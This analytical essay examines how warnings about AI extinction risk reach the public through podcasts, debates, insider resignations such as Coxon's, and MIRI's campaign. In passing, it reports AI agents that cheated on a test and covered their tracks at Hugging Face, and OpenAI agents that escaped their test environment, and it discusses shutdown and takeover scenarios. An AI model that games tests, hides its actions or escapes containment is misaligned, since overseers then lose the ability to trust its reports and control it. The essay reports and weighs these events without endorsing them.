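Joe Rogan, the comedian who hosts one of the world's most popular podcasts, was already concerned about AI safety when he interviewed Yampolskiy in July 2025. In an episode some weeks earlier, he had spent about twelve minutes on the subject and was appalled by a proposal in Congress to block regulation of AI for ten years. He opened the interview by saying that people who run AI companies tell him the technology will be a net benefit. Yampolskiy replied that this was untrue, and that they were all on record as saying AI might kill everyone, with estimates of 20% to 30%.

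He was partly right, but "all" is wrong. Amodei has given estimates of 10% to 25%, and several chief executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction. But LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had spent years telling journalists that the fear was misplaced. Rogan did not challenge the claim, and only listeners who knew the field could have noticed the mistake.

Steven Bartlett, a British entrepreneur, has given the warnings even more airtime on his podcast, The Diary of a CEO. Hinton appeared in June 2025, Yampolskiy in September and Russell in December. Bartlett's team called Hinton's episode "I Tried to Warn Them, But We've Already Lost Control!" The title implies that control has already been lost, but Hinton's warning is about superintelligence, which nobody has built yet. In the interview, Hinton also advised people to train as plumbers.

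The show's titles often mention jobs. The title of Yampolskiy's episode referred to the only five jobs that would remain in 2030, and in the episode he said unemployment could reach 99%. Talking about jobs is a shrewd way to introduce AI risk, because everyone has a stake in work and nobody needs to picture a superintelligence. However, mass unemployment is a different danger from extinction, and a listener drawn in by the topic of jobs could easily leave thinking that unemployment was the main worry.

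The Diary Of CEO has reused deadlines in its episode titles. The full title of The Diary Of CEO's *AI AGENTS EMERGENCY DEBATE* (2025), released on 12 May 2025, includes "These Jobs Won't Exist In 24 Months!" Seven months later, Bartlett's team used the same sentence, with the deadline unchanged, in the title of the interview with Bengio, The Diary Of CEO's *Creator of AI* (2025). That title also includes "We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes", which the team had used three weeks earlier for The Diary Of CEO's *AI Expert* (2025), an interview with the technology critic Tristan Harris. Because the team used the same phrase for two guests with different views and expertise, it reflects the show's house style and shouldn't count against Bengio's record as a forecaster.

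The style is also not evidence of what Bartlett believes. In August 2026 he spent almost two and a half hours interviewing Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and argues that the AI industry is a bubble. The full title of that episode, The Diary Of A CEO's *The Man Who Calls BS On AI* (2026), describes AI as "The World's Greatest SCAM".

Russell said in his interview that the head of a leading AI company had told him that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl might be the best case, because nothing less would get governments to regulate. The story is plausible, and Russell has a reputation to lose, but he did not name the executive, so listeners have only his word for it.

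Hosts also decide when to ask guests for their P(doom), and Shapira's show has a regular segment for it. In *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, Shapira asked the entrepreneur Craig Kaplan for his less than seven minutes into the debate. Kaplan said 10%, but they did not discuss how he expected a catastrophe to happen until half an hour later, so until then viewers had no clear idea what the figure was the probability of. Kaplan still called the debate one of his best podcast appearances because Shapira pushed back, and few general interviewers could have done so on the same points.

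### Two debates, and who moved

A debate guarantees an opponent but gives each speaker less time. In the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos*, Soares sat on a panel of six that included Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Kate Crawford, a scholar who studies AI's social effects. The moderator, Neil deGrasse Tyson, turned to Schmidt first. The two debates that matter most here had two speakers on each side.

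In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate in Toronto on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and Tegmark argued for it, against LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. LeCun argued, as he has elsewhere, that engineers would build in the necessary safeguards. Mitchell thought that the extinction scenarios were speculation and drew attention away from harms with better evidence.

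The organisers asked the audience to vote twice:

| | For the motion | Against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the debate | 67% | 33% |
| After the debate | 64% | 36% |

Under the series' rules, the side that increases its share of the vote wins, so LeCun and Mitchell won with 36%. Reports that the sceptics won and that most of the audience believed in the threat are both accurate.

The wording helped Bengio and Tegmark, because people who put the chance of extinction at 5% and people who put it at 95% can both agree that AI "poses" a threat. The totals also don't show how many people changed their minds. Perhaps 3% of the audience moved to LeCun and Mitchell and nobody moved the other way, or perhaps 20% moved to them and 17% left them, which would mean more than a third of the hall changed sides. People who buy tickets for a debate about AI are unlikely to resemble the public, so a three-point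 shift among them is very weak evidence of how a television audience would respond. It does make it harder to believe that two eminent advocates with a full evening will reliably win people over.

Bartlett opened his debate of 17 September 2026 by asking each guest to write down their probability of extinction and put it in an envelope. The conversation lasted more than two hours, and there was no audience vote. The Argentine news site Infobae reported the guests' answers. Yampolskiy called extinction "a guarantee" if somebody builds general superintelligence, and Soares put it at "much more" than 10%. On the other side, Zitron said zero, and Andrew McAfee, a principal research scientist at MIT, wrote approximately zero, which he described as a rounding error.

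Yampolskiy's and Zitron's answers don't contradict each other, though they look like opposite ends of a scale. Yampolskiy was talking about what happens if someone builds a superintelligence, and Zitron said zero because he doesn't believe language models, the technology behind chatbots, lead to one. They might have got further if they had spent the two hours discussing whether language models can lead to superintelligence, instead of discussing extinction.

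All four accepted what had happened at Hugging Face in July. Soares said the agents had cheated on their test and then gone out to cover their tracks. His account is closer to the independent investigation's findings than Hinton's, though it leaves out the agents' interest in the scorer. Zitron objected to making "the AI" the subject of the sentence, when companies with hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of infrastructure had run the test. He compared the situation to a chimpanzee with a gun, and told Yampolskiy and Soares that he disagreed with much of what they said but agreed that the companies were acting recklessly.

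By the end, Zitron wanted to cut the laboratories' computing power and said it was time to start arresting people. Yampolskiy said he agreed with that direction. When Bartlett asked again for a percentage, Zitron said 1%.

Zitron was the only guest who changed his estimate. He explained that the 1% was for human error with chaotic software that someone had connected to critical infrastructure, and he still gave no credence to machines with a will of their own. The change therefore shouldn't count as even a small win for Yampolskiy and Soares, because they hadn't persuaded him of their argument.

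McAfee conceded more, saying that OpenAI had done a terrible job of containing its agents, that cybersecurity had entered a new era, and that people, himself included, had underestimated AI progress for years. But he said the meeting had not changed his estimate, because delay also causes deaths. About 40,000 people a year die in road accidents in the United States, and he expects self-driving cars to prevent at least 90% of those deaths. He also distrusts any small group of technocrats who would decide which AI to allow.

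McAfee said that for him to call for regulation, an AI would have to take over Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco and run people down, with nobody able to switch it off for a week or a month. He deserves credit for naming a test, but it requires the very loss of control that Yampolskiy and Soares want governments to prevent. They think a capable system would not do this until it was too strong to stop. Safety engineers have long disagreed about whether to wait for an accident before writing a rule, and neither side here got the other to address that question.

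Even the three who wanted to slow AI down disagreed on how to do it. Soares wanted a worldwide treaty to monitor large training runs, Zitron wanted a cut in computing power, and Yampolskiy wanted a permanent ban. Bartlett offered his own theory that company heads talk about extinction in public because their employees would otherwise resign and talk about it themselves. Soares agreed, though neither of them offered any data.

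The video passed 1.6 million views on YouTube in less than a day. That figure counts how many times somebody started the video, so it doesn't measure whether viewers stayed for the concessions, most of which came late, or whether they thought better of either side afterward.

### Soares and the Riemann hypothesis

In a solo episode in November 2026, Soares reportedly told listeners that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, which governs how prime numbers are distributed. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject. The claim is easier to check than most that guests make about AI, because mathematicians have an unusually clear standard for proof.

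The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, released the 17-million-line proof on 20 November in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Andrew Sutherland of MIT began checking it the same day. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without an error, though two of his checks were still running that evening. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain Lean and its mathematical library, declared "full confidence" in the proof. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that two separate tools confirmed the theorem was the right one, and that several independently written programs accepted the proof. News stories from the first day or so that call it unverified, including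 ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), are out of date on this point.

Whether AI proved the Riemann Hypothesis is a separate question. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulate Alpöge and don't mention Claude, because a proof checker verifies whether an argument is valid, not who thought of it. The evidence for Claude's role comes from Alpöge, who wrote that he had discovered the proof "working with Claude". According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

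"AI proved the Riemann hypothesis" is roughly right but leaves out a person. It would be accurate to say that a mathematician and an AI system proved it and that, by his account, the AI did much of the hardest work. That version would serve Soares's purpose nearly as well. The mathematician works for the company that makes Claude and gave his account in the week it went public, and nobody outside the company has checked who did what. Still, mathematicians don't usually understate their own part in their greatest result.

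James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, said that no human yet fully understands the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, told the BBC that it had not decided whether to award the prize for a proof that relied so heavily on AI. Its rules require publication and at least two years of scrutiny for any solution, according to ETV Bharat.

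Soares reportedly presented the proof as one of a run of AI breakthroughs in mathematics. The run is real, but some of the results are less well established than others. In September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the institute's prize questions, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Fortune (2026) described a system with as many as 10,000 sub-agents working on parts of the problem, and a bitter controversy over how OpenAI had reached the answer. Many mathematicians find the result credible, but they have not formally recognised it. Some also accuse OpenAI of drawing on unpublished work that researchers had shared with its AI tools, which OpenAI strongly denies.

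The proof also supports only part of Soares's argument. It is strong evidence that AI can exceed people at something very difficult. But in formal mathematics, as in Go, a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded, so a system can make any number of attempts. The proof has no bearing on what goals AI systems have or whether people can correct those systems.

Soares's timescale is harder to test, because a forecast about the next decade can't yet be marked true or false. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reported in October that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. He stopped paying into his retirement account long ago for this reason, which is good evidence that he believes his forecast but not that it is right.

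For comparison, Christiano told Patel in November that, if nothing slows AI development, there is a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, as Patel (2026) summarised it in *Paul Christiano*. Later that month Patel asked Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts, and Ege Erdil, a more cautious forecaster, how likely AI was to improve so fast that it surpassed every human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They thought the gap was not very important, because either figure ought to alarm a government.

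These are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, whereas Soares was forecasting that people will die of it. If superintelligence would have a 95% chance of killing everyone, which is in the spirit of his book, then a better-than-even chance of extinction within ten years requires only about a 53% chance that somebody builds it in that time, since 0.53 × 0.95 is just over 0.5. Kokotajlo's timeline easily meets that condition, because he expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's probably doesn't, because his median date for full automation is 2040, four years after Soares's decade ends.

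## Warnings from inside the AI companies

Yudkowsky, Soares and Yampolskiy warn about AI from outside the companies that build it, so listeners may wonder how much they know about what happens there. Other warnings have come from people with inside experience, including Hinton, who left Google in May 2023; the employees who signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026; and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Coxon was much less eminent than Hinton, but his warning drew a far bigger public reaction.

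### Hinton and the letter

Hinton was 75 when he left Google, and Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls that he gave both his age and the danger of AI as reasons for leaving. His departure is weak evidence of how worried he was, because he might have retired anyway. His change of mind is stronger evidence. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Hinton told the New York Times that he used to think general AI was decades away and was lowering that estimate. He was also warning about methods he had helped to invent, which did not help his legacy.

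Lichtenberg underrates Hinton's prestige in thinking that his warning had to succeed "entirely on its own persuasive merits" because ChatGPT was five months old and AI was not yet a political grievance. Hinton already had a Turing Award, and journalists called him the "godfather of AI".

More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed "Pacing the Frontier" after OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment. The letter asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, a much milder request than the halt MIRI wants. Critics can't attribute a letter with so many signatures to one person's temperament. But the signatories kept their jobs, and with company leaders on the list, they probably risked little by signing. A company that fears losing a race also has a commercial reason to want the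 government to slow everyone down.

### Coxon's seven posts

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had worked for about three years on pretraining, the stage at which an AI model learns from vast amounts of data. He did most of that work at OpenAI and had been at Anthropic for only four months. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) counted seven posts in the X thread where Coxon announced his resignation. In the first post, Coxon said the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

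Further down the thread, Coxon wrote the line that most news reports repeated, that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. He added that this was no marketing stunt, and that executives who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* printed most of the thread, including a passage that suggests only some of the builders hold this belief. In it, Coxon said many people at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake, whereas people at Anthropic had, but felt they must win the race because nobody else would act responsibly.

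Coxon's colleagues backed him in public. Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment research, wrote in a reply that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He considered the risk from present models low but worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Tom's Guide paraphrased Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, as saying that the people closest to the technology tend to grow more concerned as they gain seniority. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". According to paddo, Amodei then said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him".

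The computer scientist Cal Newport found these replies more shocking than the resignation, because he had heard former employees make such claims since 2023. He titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Hubinger was estimating a danger, but a warning can sound like a threat when the person giving it is still helping to build the technology. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* credited Coxon with the "moral rigor" to stop and accused people like Hubinger of nihilism for carrying on.

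### What the view count measures

The view count rose from more than 115 million on 9 September (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026) to more than 150 million the next afternoon (Forlini, 2026) and 169 million on the 13th (paddo). By comparison, Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on aligning superintelligence, got 6.1 million views for the post explaining his resignation in May 2024 (Lichtenberg). Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, got about a million in 48 hours.

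Fortune (2026) wrote that Coxon's posts had reached "more than 100 million people overnight", but the figure counts views, not people. X counts a view whenever a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, even if the user scrolls past it, and can count the same person several times. It also counts each post in a thread separately, and Axios gave its figure for the post announcing the resignation. Fewer people on X may have seen the sentence about killing us all, although many others would have seen it in the news.

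Being an insider doesn't by itself explain why Coxon's warning spread as it did, since Leike and Sharma were insiders too, and Leike was far more senior. Coxon said who might die and by when. Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril" was much vaguer. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but the line he quotes from it is about OpenAI putting "shiny products" ahead of safety and doesn't mention deaths.

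Coxon also had better timing. The attack on Hugging Face was two months old, and public opinion had turned against data centres early in the year, so many people had a reason to distrust AI companies before they heard of him. Politicians of both parties responded within about 48 hours, and Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Lichtenberg offers a less flattering explanation, an availability cascade, which is Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a claim coming to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's large audience is no evidence that he was more right than Sharma. Wording, timing, colleagues' support and luck all differed, and a handful of resignations is too few to show how much each contributed.

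### How the news explained it

Coxon said very little in his posts about how an AI would kill anyone, so journalists had to supply the explanation. He helped on CNN, saying there was "no risk of extinction" right now because current models weren't intelligent enough to outsmart people on that scale. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* explained that he feared a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. The Polish broadcaster TVN24 based much of its report, *Odszedł z giganta i alarmuje*, on the CNN interview, including his account that worried people would like an international body to impose a reasonable pace but keep building because they expect others to go faster and less safely if they hold back.

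Other explanations moved further from his argument. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), Coxon himself said that AI development "doesn't look that different" from *Terminator*, a comparison outside advocates work hard to avoid. Tom's Guide gave newcomers a clear list of three dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The first two mostly involve people misusing AI, but Coxon and Hubinger were chiefly worried about the third, which the article called the most speculative. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) kept closer to their concern, saying in a single sentence that Coxon feared "self-improving" models could become too powerful to control.

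Some press coverage got details wrong. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) attributed a forecast of more than 10% by the next World Cup to the "whistleblower". The percentage was Hubinger's, for the decade to 2036. The columnist had combined it with Coxon's date, making the forecast more alarming than what either man had written. NDTV reported that Coxon had left Anthropic after three years, but he had been there for four months. That mistake matters too, because readers may trust him partly for how long he worked there.

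Forlini complained that Coxon never answered the essential question of what people are supposed to do. Coxon had said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models. But he addressed his appeal to "lab researchers", asking them to call for different conditions, which very few of the people who saw it could do.

### Who believes an insider, and about what

In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. Some students were told that an article about atomic submarines was by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Students were more likely to adopt an article's view if they trusted its source, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that people give weight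 to a speaker who seems to be arguing against his own interest. In their study, a convicted criminal was unpersuasive when he argued for weaker courts and much more persuasive when he argued for stronger ones.

If these findings carry over, Hinton's fame should have won him more agreement than an unknown researcher would get, at least at first, and Coxon should have gained credibility by giving up his Anthropic shares. He left two months before any of them would have vested, and he told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* put the sacrifice in its headline. The sacrifice looked larger in November, when Anthropic went public at $1.5 trillion and most of his former colleagues became multimillionaires, according to the French news agency AFP in Boursorama's *"Dingue"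 de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026).

But Coxon had kept his shares in OpenAI. At Stanford University on 9 November, the political scientist Robert Reich asked whether they undermined his credibility. Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" and explained, "I like money, bro" (NDTV, *I Like Money, Bro*). After several days of ridicule, he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations (The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, 2026). He would have gained more credibility by offering before anyone ridiculed him. Even a large sacrifice shows only that a person is sincere, since people have given up fortunes for beliefs that turned out to be false.

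It is harder to predict how listeners will react to Hubinger, because they disagree about whether his warnings serve his interests. Those who think talk of extinction hurts Anthropic will believe he is speaking against his employer, while those who suspect it makes the company's products sound powerful before a share sale will treat it as advertising.

How much an insider knows also depends on the claim. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, who thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI is likely to do soon but found him plausible on how people in the two companies think. That seems right. Coxon heard colleagues call the next year or two "crunch time", and Hubinger, who could have contradicted him, backed him up. Coxon has much less of an advantage in judging whether AI will kill people by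 2030. He has seen the pace of progress up close, but nobody inside or outside the companies has observed a superintelligence. Talking Points Memo adds that most insiders know little about the fields in which they expect the catastrophe to start. Coxon also did not expose any misconduct, although Axios called him a whistleblower. He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but was worried it would have to.

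His colleagues' support is also less independent than it looks. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, and the company attracts people who already worry about AI risk, including Coxon, who moved there hoping for more emphasis on safety. Hubinger, Marks and Benton hear the same arguments at work every day, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said that many researchers he knew of held the same belief, which suggests that it isn't peculiar to Anthropic, but he worked on safety too. The pattern Marks described, in which senior staff worry more, may exist because they know more or because colleagues who don't worry leave before they become senior. To find out which, somebody would have to follow the same employees for years, including those who leave.

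Hubinger's 10% is more pessimistic than the median researcher's answer in a December 2024 survey, though that was also 10%. The survey, reported by Hanania in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, asked about extreme disempowerment as well as extinction, while Hubinger's figure covers only extinction within ten years. Harford describes a project in which AI systems forecast a less than 5% chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050. Neither Hubinger's figure nor the AI forecast has a tested method behind it, which is the main complaint in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. Hubinger's position adds little authority to his percentage, but it adds a great deal to his statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, because making that plan is his job.

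### Testimony in place of argument

Outside advocates ask their audience to follow an argument through several steps. Coxon skipped nearly all of that argument in his posts and used no analogies about anthills or coffee. Readers only had to believe that he was reporting his colleagues' views correctly.

Coxon was reporting what the people building AI believe, while Yudkowsky was predicting what would happen. The difference wasn't simply that Coxon used plainer words. Yudkowsky's forecast in TIME that "literally everyone on Earth will die" is as plain as anything Coxon wrote, and parts of Coxon's thread are technical, such as his question about whether to start "a superintelligent RL run" (RL is reinforcement learning, a way of training a model by rewarding what it does well). A sceptic could answer Yudkowsky by finding a weak step in his reasoning. To dismiss Coxon's report, a sceptic had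 to suppose that he was lying or had badly misjudged his colleagues, which became difficult once Hubinger had replied.

The drawback of relying on testimony is that it leaves readers without reasons to weigh when experts disagree. Someone convinced by Coxon who then heard LeCun say that engineers will build in safeguards would have only one expert's word against another's. MIRI's longer argument at least gives reasons why the safeguards might fail.

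Coxon told Reich he was not sure he had been right to leave, because he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and he didn't rule out going back. Ten days later, outside Anthropic's headquarters, he told AFP that there probably wasn't enough time left for that research and that only political action would slow the companies down.

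## What the campaigners set out to do

MIRI concluded before Coxon did that research would not be enough and that the solution had to be political. In a 2024 strategy document, MIRI said it aimed to convince the major powers to shut down worldwide development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Much of what its speakers have done since, including the book, follows from that plan. Other campaigners share MIRI's fear but differ in how bluntly they speak and how much they ask for.

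### Why MIRI asks for a halt

Politicians form coalitions by trading concessions, and MIRI expects this to turn any law meant to keep humanity alive into an ineffective compromise. It thinks politicians will pass a strong enough law only if they personally understand that misaligned superintelligence would "kill everyone, including their children". MIRI therefore wrote that it wanted to "shatter" the Overton window rather than shift it.

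MIRI's main audience is policymakers and their staff. Some of them can't check technical claims, so MIRI also wants to reach their advisers, particularly people with national security experience who are used to thinking about risk. It wants to reach the public because elected politicians try to please voters. It also keeps talking to technical readers because they can find its mistakes. It believes that these readers, once convinced, are the hardest for a charismatic campaign to win back.

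MIRI does not expect to persuade a large majority of recognised AI experts, and doesn't think it has to. This is risky because a senator who hears that everyone will die is likely to ask what other experts think, and MIRI will need an answer when most of them give much lower odds.

MIRI divides its output into "rock" content, such as a website or a book, which stays useful for years, and "wave" content, which reacts to the news and appears mostly on social media and in the press. MIRI imagines a person who hears about the danger on a talk show, looks MIRI up, reads the website or a book, and then subscribes to a newsletter that keeps the subject on their mind. In 2024 it decided to start with the rock content, and planned a new website for beginners, a short book, and an online reference for details the book would leave out.

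It also decided to leave protests and demonstrations of frightening AI abilities to others. It reasoned that demonstrations of the abilities that worry it most would come too late. It hoped to find a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were already a bottleneck, and Soares now does much of that work.

MIRI could test the rock-and-wave cycle fairly easily, by counting how many people who arrive after an interview go on to read something long and subscribe. The only decisive test for the halt is an international agreement that stops large training runs and lets inspectors confirm it. MIRI also asked governments and AI companies to prepare an "off-switch", meaning controls on computing power and legal procedures that would let them halt dangerous development if they ever decided to. This is a smaller request and could succeed sooner. It is easy to tell whether a government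 has an off-switch, because its officials would know where the large clusters of chips are and somebody would have the authority to order them to stop.

### The book as a campaign

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* went on sale on 16 September 2025. A month earlier, peterbarnett (2025), a MIRI employee, asked people to preorder it in *Consider Preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wrote that he understood why some people found Yudkowsky's other writing "off-putting or arrogant", and promised that the book was more accessible and more measured.

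Yudkowsky and Soares gave their book a stark title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and write in it that they "do not mean that as hyperbole". Soares has since explained the title more gently. In an interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame, *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), he compared it to a warning that everyone on a bus will die if it goes over a cliff. A tree on the cliff face might catch the bus, he said, but it makes sense to stop before arguing about the exact odds. He also likes to point out that the title begins with "if".

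The bus comparison is sensible but, unlike the title, it allows for luck. People who have only seen the cover will think Soares is more certain than he is, which is awkward for an organisation that wants people to take its words literally.

MIRI (2025) assessed the campaign about ten weeks after the book was published. The book had reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list. Its endorsers included Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. They also included a retired three-star general and several former directors of the White House National Security Council, the kind of people MIRI had hoped to reach. Yudkowsky and Soares had talked to the science YouTuber Hank Green and the political show *Breaking Points*, as well as to Klein and Harris. Reviewers were sharply divided. The book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned, which MIRI had expected,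 since its purpose was to raise an alarm.

MIRI published the book's chart position, seventh, but not the number of copies sold. A chart position depends on what else is selling that week. It also partly reflects how well MIRI organised its existing supporters, because advance orders concentrate sales in the first week. Even a sales figure would not show whether buyers finished the book or could explain its argument.

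MIRI said it was too early to judge the book's impact confidently. It reported that journalists now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence, and that members of Congress had said the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. The second result matters more to MIRI's strategy. But politicians are often polite to authors, and MIRI reported their praise in an appeal for donations, so their public actions are better evidence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall that Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress in January. It would be stronger evidence still if a member sponsored a halt and gave MIRI's reason for it.

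The appeal sought $4.4 million from donors and raised just over $1.8 million, enough to secure all of a $1.6 million matching grant. When a potential donor asked which of MIRI's projects had succeeded and how it could tell, an employee replied that the book felt like a clear success, but named no test that it had passed. MIRI's hiring plans included someone to measure which messages and arguments were working. That person would have been more useful before the launch, because nobody can now measure what readers thought before the book came out.

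MIRI promised "ambitious experimentation" in 2026 and admitted that it had neglected other work because of the book. It planned to make less new material and help other people explain the danger to their own audiences. It also launched AI StopWatch, a news and analysis channel where it could regularly publish the wave content it had postponed.

### Candour or moderation

Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic, and to build credibility rather than risk it by sounding strange. MIRI gave three reasons for refusing. Other organisations already take the diplomatic approach, and many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but say something weaker in public. Audiences are tired of political language and know when someone is manipulating them. And a request as large as a worldwide halt makes no sense unless people hear the full reason for it.

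Mitch, a former high school English teacher who joined MIRI's communications team in 2024, described the team's rules in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*. MIRI doesn't ask for a halt as a way to bargain for a weaker law. Its writers may not use arguments they know to be flawed, or phrases that might provoke partisan feelings. Mitch admitted that the team was struggling to meet such high standards, and that he was disappointed by how little it had published in six months.

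One reader told Mitch that MIRI was damaging its credibility by sounding too certain. The reader thought MIRI should say that nobody knows how hard alignment is, that experts disagree widely, and that building superintelligence before finding out would be reckless. The reader argued that a 50% chance of everyone dying should be alarming enough, but then had second thoughts, because some people might hear "50%" and decide to take the chance. A MIRI employee, speaking only for himself, answered that MIRI states its own view and has never claimed to speak for a consensus. That answer defends MIRI's honesty well, but it doesn't address the reader's worry about whether people will believe MIRI.

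Another reader told MIRI that a shutdown was premature because the case for it rested on informal arguments and analogies. He put the chance of catastrophe this century below 20%. Someone with that estimate is being candid when he calls for something milder than a halt. Only people who privately agree with MIRI are holding back, and outsiders can't tell how many there are.

In *Book Review*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that the moderates and MIRI both sincerely believe what they say, and that each side also thinks its own message is better public relations. The moderates think caution keeps them on good terms with government, industry and universities, while MIRI thinks the public is sick of cautious language. People tend to believe that what they already want to say is also what works, so without data, neither side's confidence is strong evidence that its message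 works better.

MIRI had not lost its access by December 2025, although the moderates' advice implies that its bluntness would have that effect, and MIRI itself had accepted that people might stop inviting it for a while. By then, a committee of the Canadian House of Commons had invited its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, to testify, and a UN scientific advisory board had invited one of its researchers to speak. However, committees often invite witnesses whose advice they don't intend to follow.

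If MIRI is right about candour, people who used to soften their views should start to state them openly. Hubinger and his colleagues spoke plainly after Coxon resigned, but they were responding to Coxon, so MIRI deserves little of the credit. For the moderates to be proved right, a legislature needs to pass a modest law and later strengthen it. If legislators lose interest after passing the modest law, MIRI will have been right about compromise.

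### Argument, marketing and a Czech experiment

Yudkowsky's TIME article persuaded John Sherman that AI is dangerous, and he started a podcast, *For Humanity*, to warn other people. In its 24th episode he criticised two communities allied with MIRI that have worried about AI for longer than most: the rationalists, who gather around LessWrong and try to reason carefully, and the effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways to do good. He complained that they refuse to use ordinary marketing because they want to keep their reasoning pure, even though they believe everyone might die.

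The usual objection to marketing is that it works equally well for true and false claims, so it favours whoever has more money, which in this dispute is the AI companies. A careful argument should work better when it is right, at least with people who have time to follow it. But many voters and politicians don't have that time, and a campaign that reaches only people who do may be too small to matter.

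One LessWrong reader suggested dividing the work, so that the forum would keep its standards while other organisations campaigned. Such a split is harder for MIRI, which wants to be both careful and popular. Mitch wrote that when his team makes its writing engaging, the team worries that readers will assume it is selling something and discount what it says.

An AI safety researcher has tried explaining AI risk to a mass audience with very little marketing. Over about a year he gave interviews in Czech to major newspapers, public radio, national television and popular podcasts. He chose Czech partly because it was safe to experiment in. He could do less good in a small language, but misunderstandings and badly chosen phrases rarely spread beyond it.

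He advises people to explain the risk and answer questions rather than try to persuade. He looks for a small version of each problem that listeners already understand. When an interviewer asked whether people could just shut an AI system down, he said that in theory they could also shut down the New York Stock Exchange, but in practice too many people would defend it. This answer is better than the comparison with computer viruses, because it shows why people might choose not to use an off-switch that works. He avoids describing any one disaster in detail, because listeners think of a way to prevent that disaster and assume they have dealt with the risk.

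His advice about experts who disagree is also useful. He told Czech readers that LeCun's confidence rests partly on comparisons with raising children and regulating companies. Readers can judge these comparisons without learning how neural networks work, because they already know something about children and companies.

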